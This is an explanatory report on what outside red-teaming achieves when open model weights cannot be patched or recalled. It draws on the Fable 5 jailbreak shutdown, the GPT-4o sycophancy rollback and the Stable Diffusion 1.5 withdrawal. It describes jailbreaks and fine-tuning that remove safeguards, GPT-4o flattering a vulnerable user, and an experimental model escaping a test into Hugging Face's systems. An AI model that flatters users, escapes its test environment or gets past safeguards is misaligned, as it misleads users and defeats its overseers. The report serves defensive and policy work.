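# What outside red-teaming is worth when a model's weights cannot be patched or recalled

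## What does it mean that open weights cannot be patched or recalled?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer has put its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, on a public site such as Hugging Face. With many of the best-known AI models, the developer instead keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests and get answers without getting a copy of the model.

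Companies, government institutes and independent researchers test AI models for dangerous or faulty behaviour. If they find a fault in a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change it there, and the change reaches everyone who uses the model. If the weights are public, the developer can correct only the copies it holds.

### Weights, requests and downloads

A language model turns text into numbers, runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. After training, the weights are an ordinary file that a person can copy, store and pass on.

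The file need not be very large. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one has about 117 billion weights in a file of roughly 61 gigabytes and runs on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre graphics processor. The smaller one takes up about 13 gigabytes and runs on machines with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. The most capable open models are far bigger and need more powerful hardware, which users can rent from a cloud company.

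People can reach an API-served model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can check inputs and outputs, refuse some customers, and replace the model overnight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, describes other forms of release short of open weights. Some developers offer a model only inside a single app, and some let API customers adapt a model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer loses control once the weights are available for download.

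"Open source" is a loose term for downloadable models. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that restricts very little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An outsider can therefore usually examine the finished model in detail but cannot look up what it was trained on.

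Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training did, and it is why many people want open weights. A team in Singapore, for example, built a model for the languages of Southeast Asia on top of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. That team is a downstream deployer, a person or company that builds a product or a modified model on someone else's weights. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning with no bad intent can bring out harmful behaviour in a model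 that was fairly safe as released.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks, flaws and red-teaming

Some safeguards against harmful use are in the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests and answers. A developer that serves its model through an API can use both kinds. If it publishes the weights instead, it can publish a filter too, but the person who downloads the model decides whether to switch the filter on.

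A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. It relies on the wording or form of the request and doesn't change the weights, so it can work against both API-served and open-weight models. Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals altogether.

"Flaw" is a wider term that covers any behaviour that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. A successful jailbreak points to a flaw, but so does a medical model that recommends dangerous doses to patients who asked in good faith, or a coding model that writes insecure programs.

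Red-teaming means trying to make a model fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. Developers do much of it themselves. Outside testers, who are not the developer's employees, include contractors, government institutes, academics invited by the developer, and uninvited hobbyists. A patch, a term borrowed from ordinary software, is a change that removes or blocks a flaw in a model already in use. A recall withdraws the model so that nobody can keep using it.

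### What a developer gives up on release day

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot change those copies, find them, switch them off, or see what anyone does with them. If the developer later learns of a flaw, it can still publish a corrected version and take down the original page.

Bengio and colleagues similarly write that no one can roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are public. They consider deletion by hosting sites a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can still get a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded again. They add that the host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

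OpenAI's model card warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models to get past refusals or to optimise directly for harm, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness on the day it launches the product. Supporters of open models don't dispute the point either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such systems the lifeblood of open research but says that no one can roll back a release. Casper and colleagues, who include a researcher at Hugging Face, note that OpenAI withdrew a faulty April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it served from its own machines, but had no such option with gpt-oss-120b.

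Open weights "cannot be patched" in the sense that a developer can write a patch but cannot make people who already have the weights install it. Ordinary software has a similar problem, since many people never install updates, but most users of a faulty program at least want it fixed. With AI models, that depends on the flaw. A hospital whose model gives bad advice wants the corrected version, but someone who keeps a model because it will help with fraud does not, and can keep using the old one.

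The claim also applies to copies, and many people who use open-weight models never download one, but send requests to a company that runs the model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, by Mozilla's count. A company that serves an open model can add a filter or move its customers to a corrected version, much as the developer of a closed model would, but the original developer has to persuade each company separately.

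Losing the ability to monitor a model matters nearly as much as losing control of it. An API operator can ask who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can oversee an open-weight model this way. Casper and colleagues point out that such models are often modified and redistributed several times in different countries, which makes it hard to track their spread or determine who is accountable for a harm. Downstream deployers inherit the original model's flaws along with its abilities. So when an outside tester reports a flaw in published weights, the developer may be unable to tell which products contain it or whether anyone is exploiting it.

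### How capable the copies are, and how many exist

Open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. If they were years behind, permanence would matter less, because a flawed copy could do little that was new.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lead of closed models grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model.

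Other estimates are similar. In a May 2026 analysis, the research organisation Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Its page *Open-weight models* gives about three months for October 2025. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. These estimates use different tests and dates, so the increase from three months to four may mean little. They also compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the best existing models would be longer than these estimates.

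The lag also varies by subject and is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well in October 2026 as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, compared with 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 165 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both from April. They caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

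Claude Mythos Preview shows what a gap of that length means. Anthropic judged the model so good at building cyberattacks that it gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong cyberattack abilities. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so it would help to have a second tester check their findings on the safeguards. Epoch AI's scores broadly support their findings on ability, placing GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos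 Preview.

Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could use public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers can send the fixes to their users, but Z.ai has no comparable way to update the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

There are a great many copies of open models. People downloaded GLM-5.3 about 410,000 times in the first weeks after its release on 4 September 2026, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models. Casper and colleagues report over 3 million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face alone. China's industry ministry puts cumulative downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, according to People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026).

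These download counts are a poor measure of how many people have a model. One company's automated systems may download the same file hundreds of times, while a copy passed from one person to another on a disk isn't counted. But a recall would have to reach every copy that someone might misuse, and at this scale the exact number hardly affects its chance of success.

Permanence is also useful, because people who hold a model's weights can use it without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot later take it away. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, cites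 this as an example of how developer-controlled restrictions can hinder defenders.

The same freedom lets testers examine an open model from the inside, alter it, and run it as often as their budget allows, without depending on an account that the developer could close. Bengio and colleagues think that with more people able to look, harmful flaws are more likely to be found, though not certain to be. Publishing the weights thus makes flaws easier to find but much harder to remove. In ordinary software, a bug report is valuable mostly because it leads to a repair. What is it worth to find a flaw after release, and to whom, if nobody can remove it from the copies?

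## What happens when outsiders find a flaw in an API-served model?

Anthropic withdrew and repaired Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak report in June 2026, and OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after many complaints in April 2025. Both companies had a fix in place within weeks, but each fix had drawbacks or gaps.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners who use it to defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included smaller AI systems that act as filters against cyberattacks. When a filter triggers, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

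Filters make mistakes, so Anthropic set these to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter should then reach only the harmless requests it was blocking out of caution, not dangerous ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic did note at launch that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. The company also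 expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

The US government learned of one such flaw, in Anthropic's Fable 5, within three days. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, had found a prompting technique that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The thousands of hours of earlier testing had either missed this technique or not led Anthropic to block it. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the US Treasury Secretary.

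At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, an order that limits who may have access to a technology. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. When Anthropic later tested other models, it found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic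 had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and is critical of Anthropic's filters, also thinks that other leading models would have found the same bugs.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new filter to recognise the behaviour described in the report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

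The repair made the model less useful for ordinary work, because the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so it is hard to judge whether the 99% justified the extra false alarms. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that it did not. She points out that people who defend software spend all day on routine coding and debugging, and that most of the organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers, meanwhile, can use open-weight and foreign models.

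Anthropic has since loosened its filters. On 7 August it retrained the biology filter, which had blocked almost every biology question at launch. In Anthropic's tests, this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It loosened the cybersecurity filters in the next version of the model. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company promises users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interruptions per session, partly because it now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

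A few months after the shutdown, Anthropic was offering much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. This supports Anthropic's view that the June finding was a borderline case. It also shows an advantage of hosting a model, since the developer can start with strict safeguards, see which ones get in people's way, and relax them for everyone. An open-weight developer could also relax its safeguards, because users would choose to download a less restrictive version, but it would have much more trouble tightening them.

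### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, in one of its regular updates to the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could also fuel a user's anger or encourage impulsive decisions. No one had to jailbreak or attack the model to cause this. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of the replies that users reported. In one, ChatGPT responded with praise to a user who wrote about having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

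OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the response day by day. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

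OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A few of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had reacted well. It now thinks that was the wrong decision. It suspects that several training changes combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

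The people who exposed the flaw were mostly ordinary users who noticed that the chatbot had become strange. Few were red-teamers in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues also credit outside evaluation with identifying the flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI concluded that some faults in tone and style show up only in real use, and it promised to test for sycophancy and to let volunteers try some updates early.

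A rollback does not correct the answers people have already received. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI told users they might have been talking to a faulty version. It also points out that by July 2025 the company had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The restored version was better, but sycophancy remained a problem across the industry.

### The tools that come with control of the servers

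The two companies used four tools between them. OpenAI's new system prompt took effect overnight but only partly fixed the problem. The rollback took a day and was possible because OpenAI still had an earlier version that worked better. Anthropic's filter dealt with one kind of behaviour without changing the model, but Fable 5 was offline for almost three weeks before it returned with the filter in place. Switching the model off was by far the quickest way to stop misuse, but it also cut off every legitimate user, including people who were using it to find and fix security holes.

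Control of the servers also lets a developer keep records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it store their data for 30 days so it could investigate new jailbreaks and stop attacks that succeeded. Business customers disliked this, so Anthropic is building a system that keeps the records on the customer's own cloud storage. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. A developer may therefore end up less able to monitor its model than hosting would allow.

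The last tool is control over accounts. A developer can close accounts, and it can also give customers different levels of access, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Closing accounts works badly against an organised group. Anthropic describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's answers and use them to copy its abilities, a method called distillation. It responded by limiting what new API accounts can do, which blocks one well-known way of extracting the model's reasoning.

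Distillation also limits how fully a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Someone who has trained another model on its answers keeps that model and can publish it with weaker safeguards or none. But the copy has only some of the original's abilities, and making it takes far more work than downloading published weights.

### Where repair falls short

Anthropic's figure of 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. We can infer little from it about how the filter would do against a related technique that someone invents later. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aims to make serious ones slow and expensive to develop, and to find them before criminals do.

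Serious flaws still turn up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point to a recent universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Earlier research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it examined, all by combining simple techniques that were already public. But they also say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Results also differ between models. By the time it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of its cybersecurity filters that it rated as critical.

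A developer also has to receive the report and decide to act on it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for such problems. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which outsiders report security problems. Google explains that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique or to learn whether anybody had read the report.

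OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The companies then judge the findings by unpublished criteria. Even FAR.AI, a non-profit run by Gleave that tests models for many of the leading developers before release, has limited influence. In Gleave's experience, the developers listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it, and do not guarantee a fix. Because FAR.AI does this work for a living, it would probably benefit if developers had to take outside findings more seriously. Such self-interest less easily explains the reports of the unanswered email and the exclusions.

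The response to Fable 5 was fast partly because the government had forced Anthropic to act. Afterwards the company opened a channel where anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, although it does not pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the channel because of outside pressure, since its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks is still closed. They want an independent body to receive reports and pass them to every affected developer.

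Anthropic has also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to obtain. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale might have given the government a reason to wait, or at least given both sides specific criteria to debate.

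Hosted models are easier to repair than open ones, but the difference is one of degree. Some holders of open weights will switch to a corrected version. The developer of a hosted model may ignore the report, and even if it issues a fix, the fix can miss related attacks and interfere with harmless work.

A developer can withdraw an API-served model from every user, but it cannot recall published weights. Anthropic could cut off all Fable 5 users on the day the directive arrived. If it had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the directive, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware could have kept using the model, including the foreign nationals the order was meant to exclude.

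## What can still be fixed after the weights have been downloaded?

A developer can correct an open model after release, but the correction helps only if other people act on it. Users have to switch to the new version or install a filter, websites have to take down the old file, and companies that run the model for customers have to stop offering the old version. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, shows how hard this is. Researchers found child abuse images in its training data in 2023, but its main download page stayed up for another eight months, and copies were still online in the summer of 2026.

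### The attempt to withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) traces the origins of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Thorn is a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. Runway released the model in October 2022, building on work with CompVis, a research group at the University of Munich, and Stability AI provided the computing power. The training pictures came from LAION-5B, a list of more than 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, compiled by the non-profit LAION. In June 2023, Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that offenders were using the model to make sexual images of children.

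In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, said that someone outside Stanford had noticed suspicious content in the dataset, could not get anyone to act, and brought the problem to the observatory. He explained that the law does not allow researchers to go looking for abuse images, so his team used software to compare digital fingerprints of the pictures with databases of known abuse images. A Canadian child-protection organisation then checked the matches. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known abuse images. This work was possible only because LAION had published its data. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish theirs.

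LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from the press a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

In August 2024, LAION removed 2,236 links from its list because they were suspected of leading to abuse images, though many of the links were probably dead. It deleted about 65 million other entries at the same time so that nobody could easily pick out the suspect links by comparing the old list with the new one. People who still have the old list can delete the same entries from their own copies. This makes the update a real patch for something already downloaded, though it works only for those who apply it.

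The patch did not change models already trained on the dataset, and Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models. He wanted websites to stop distributing any model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures. "Legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download," he said, according to Fortune (2023). At the end of December 2023, he knew of no site that had removed such a model.

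A proper repair would have meant training a new model on different data. Removing the abuse images alone would not have been enough, because the model had also learned from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, and could combine the two. In a passage that appears in 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024), the Stanford researchers wrote that the abuse images probably influenced the model's output, but not necessarily by much.

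In the summer of 2024, two AI safety specialists, David Evan Harris and David Willner, began asking why people could still download the model. Their IEEE Spectrum article *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that Hugging Face had recorded over 6 million downloads in the past month, more than for any other image generator on the site. Hugging Face did not answer their question directly, but replied that it does not tolerate child abuse material and encourages people to use a safer variant of the model.

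On Thursday 29 August, Runway took its page down. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that had not been actively maintained. Harris had contacted Runway only days earlier. Thorn thinks the questions probably prompted the removal but has no confirmation.

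Within nine days of Runway taking down Stable Diffusion v1.5, users had put a copy on another Hugging Face page. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* listing showed 3.77 million downloads in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November, figures that normally cover the previous month. In July 2026 the site also had an archive copy on a page called *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, whose uploader explained that Runway had removed the original.

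Civitai, a site popular with people who make AI pornography, also kept the model, along with hundreds derived from it. A spokesperson told Harris and Willner that Civitai would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse, which Thorn and Stanford had published more than a year earlier.

The removal may have reduced downloads, since the later figures are well below 6 million. But by then the model was three years old and far behind newer image generators, so some of its users would have left anyway.

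### Corrected versions, warnings and filters

Stable Diffusion users had safer versions to switch to. Stability AI, which released the later models in the series, says it trained them on filtered data and gave them robust safeguards against child abuse images. Many users disliked the more heavily filtered models and stayed with version 1.5.

A corrected version works best when the people using the faulty one are unhappy with it. Even then, it may not reach products that other companies have built on the old model. A company that has fine-tuned the old weights can't just add the developer's correction to its own model. It usually has to fine-tune the new version and test the result again. A small team may decide this isn't worth the trouble, and if the person who made the modified model has lost interest, nobody will do it.

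Adding a warning takes much less work than repairing the flaw. The developer can put it in the model card, the document published with a model to describe its uses and limits. A bug bounty at the DEF CON hacking conference was aimed at changes of this kind. A warning can help even if nobody knows how to repair the flaw. For example, a clinic that learns that a model gives unreliable advice about doses can stop asking it for that advice.

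But people who downloaded the weights last year have little reason to look at the model card again, and people who use a product built on the model may never have seen it. The developer also has no control over the card on somebody else's copy. For example, somebody re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Hugging Face and edited its card (*Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, as of August 2026). The uploader marked the changes in colour and added a notice that Runway had retired the original, but could just as easily have deleted any warnings.

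The developer or anyone else can also publish a separate filter that deployers run beside the model. Runway did this from the start. Days before the removal, the files on Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page included a safety checker, a second model that screens images.

Unlike a corrected version, a new filter can be added without changing the model underneath, so the same filter may work with many derived models, including those their makers no longer update. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 this way, adding a filter and leaving the model unchanged. But Anthropic could put its filter in front of every user, whereas the deployer of an open model has to install the filter, pay to run it and accept that it will sometimes block harmless requests. Casper and colleagues still think filters can be very valuable to release with open models. A filter can protect the customers of a company that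 chooses to use one, but it can't stop someone from running a private copy without it to produce what it would block.

### Websites and companies that run models

When a hosting site or the uploader removes a model, people using it in ordinary ways are often the first to notice. Many programs fetch a model automatically from a fixed address and stop working when that address does. After Runway's page disappeared, the Hugging Face user muhammad-mujtaba-ai told others to use a different copy in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*.

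Removal therefore causes some inconvenience and gives people a reason to reconsider which model they use. It would have caused more inconvenience if the large sites had acted together, but Thorn found no sign that GitHub or Civitai had followed Runway's example. According to Thorn, some companies hesitate because they don't know which models are affected, some have no technology for detecting abuse images at scale, and those whose business is offering models for download have a financial reason to keep offering them. Bad publicity and possible legal liability are reasons to remove the models.

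Unlike download sites, companies that run models for paying customers can refuse individual requests as well as drop a model altogether. At least two had not dropped Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its original page was withdrawn. DeepInfra still listed it in September 2025, and Replicate was quoting a price of about five cents a run in January 2026. These companies may have had their own filters, so the listings do not prove that customers could make illegal images there.

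Blocking by such companies doesn't stop people who have the hardware to run the model themselves. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small enough to run on a home computer, so many people can avoid the block. Fewer could do so with the biggest language models, which need equipment that few people own. Misusers could still rent the equipment and load the weights themselves, but they would need more money and skill, and would have to open an account with a cloud company. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

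Some misuse can be blocked at points further from the model. In December 2023 the analysis firm Graphika found dozens of services that turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, many of them based on open image generators. Customers could find them through Google and pay by credit card. Harris and Willner want app stores to remove such services, search engines to hide them and payment companies to refuse them. These measures wouldn't change the weights, but they could stop a schoolchild who wants a fake picture of a classmate and doesn't know how to run a model.

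### Licences that require updates

The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), seems written with this problem in mind. It requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version" of the model.

Nobody appears to have enforced this clause, and doing so would be difficult because the licensor would first have to find out who was running an old version, often on a private computer. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) argues that new tools are needed to track whether people obey even the better-known terms in such licences, the bans on harmful uses.

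It is also unclear what would count as the latest version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway released 1.5, but Stability AI released the later models in the series, and some of them need more powerful hardware or give quite different results. A user who stayed with 1.5 for those reasons could argue that the newer models were separate products. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* also explains that Stable Diffusion 2 and its successor, Stable Diffusion XL, use a revised licence, whose main change was to drop the duty to update.

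The clause in Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence also reserves the licensor's right to restrict misuse of the model "remotely or otherwise", as does a related licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licences. But a legal right to restrict the model remotely does not give the licensor a way to do it, and a copy of the weights can run on a computer with no internet connection.

People who pass on a model under this family of licences must include its bans on harmful use as an enforceable term in their own agreements with users. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a critique of the licence's wording, points out that they are not required to enforce those bans, and that the licence leaves open who could go to court to do so.

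A licence can still influence a company with a legal department, which will usually try to follow the terms even if no one is checking. If a court found a breach, it could order the user to stop or pay damages, but this is unlikely to worry someone who makes illegal images of children and already risks prison.

### How long old versions and their flaws survive

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most-downloaded image generator on Hugging Face almost two years after its release, although safer models had been available for much of that time. A year after Runway withdrew it, the main replacement copy was still getting millions of downloads a month. This suggests users of open models can be very slow to switch to other models, but the evidence comes from only one, unusually popular model.

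There seem to be no good figures on how many of the model's users switched to a safer version. Download counts can't show this, partly because they leave out people who downloaded the model in 2022 and still use that copy. To measure uptake properly, someone would have to track which model each user in a group was running before and after a correction came out.

We know even less about inherited flaws. Thiel told Hendrix that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They may not all have its faults to the same degree, because further training can weaken or strengthen a behaviour. Thiel said that people had mostly used further training to make the models better at producing explicit images. To find out how many derived models had inherited a particular flaw, a researcher would have to test them one by one, and could test only those that somebody had published.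 Casper and colleagues list tracking modified models among the field's unsolved technical problems.

### Reach

An update can be popular and still prevent little harm if the people who ignore it are the ones causing the harm. A useful measure of a remedy is therefore its reach, the share of the model's harmful use that it affects.

Suppose a hundred clinics use the same open model equally often, and it sometimes recommends dangerous doses. If ninety of them install a corrected version, the correction has a reach of 90% for that flaw. Suppose the model is also good at writing fraudulent emails, and all the fraud comes from ten people unconnected to the clinics. If those ten keep the old version, a correction that stops the model from writing such emails has a reach of zero, even though most of the model's users have installed it.

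A remedy can reach many users and still work poorly. For example, a filter might cover every customer of a large company but miss half the requests it should catch.

For most flaws, nobody can calculate reach this neatly, because nobody knows how much harmful use there is or who is responsible for it. But we can often say whether reach is likely to be high or low. Careful companies don't want their products to give dangerous advice or produce illegal pictures, so they will usually act on a clear warning. Better information could also remove some of the obstacles that Thorn found among them, such as not knowing which models are affected.

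Hobbyists are harder to predict. Thorn has not interviewed them, but from what it has seen, they disagree about whether AI-generated abuse images cause harm, and many doubt that the proposed remedies would work. Their choices matter because they and informal groups made most of the derived models that offenders prefer. Even if the original developers had cleaned their training data before release, Thorn thinks the benefit would have been limited unless the people who fine-tuned the model had taken the same care.

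Fixes reach almost none of the people who want the harm. These people have no use for a corrected version or a filter, and they can ignore a warning or a licence. Taking down a download page affects only those who have not yet made a copy and cannot find one elsewhere. In late 2024 Thorn reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating abuse images in the dark-web communities it studies. Thorn wants companies to publish figures on how much of this material there is before and after each remedy, which would be a much better test of reach than counting downloads.

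## Which flaws in an open model are worth finding after release?

The value of finding a flaw in a published model depends on who would exploit it and who can respond. Reporting that clever wording gets the model to help with fraud does little good if the fraudsters have the weights, but a report that a stranger's email can trick it is useful to every company that uses the model to read email.

Flaws in open models fall roughly into four groups: those that let people who hold the weights misuse the model, those that let outsiders attack products built on it, those that hurt honest users, and harmful behaviour that someone planted during training. A flaw can belong to more than one group. A jailbreak hardly matters to someone running a private copy, for example, but it may matter a lot to a company whose chatbot is open to the public.

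### Misuse by people who hold the weights

People who hold the weights don't need a jailbreak, because they can train the refusals away. Many don't have to do that themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has already modified. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Other users have repackaged many of these models, and their copies stay up if the original disappears. A newly published jailbreak therefore adds little to what these people can already do, and fixing it would barely limit them.

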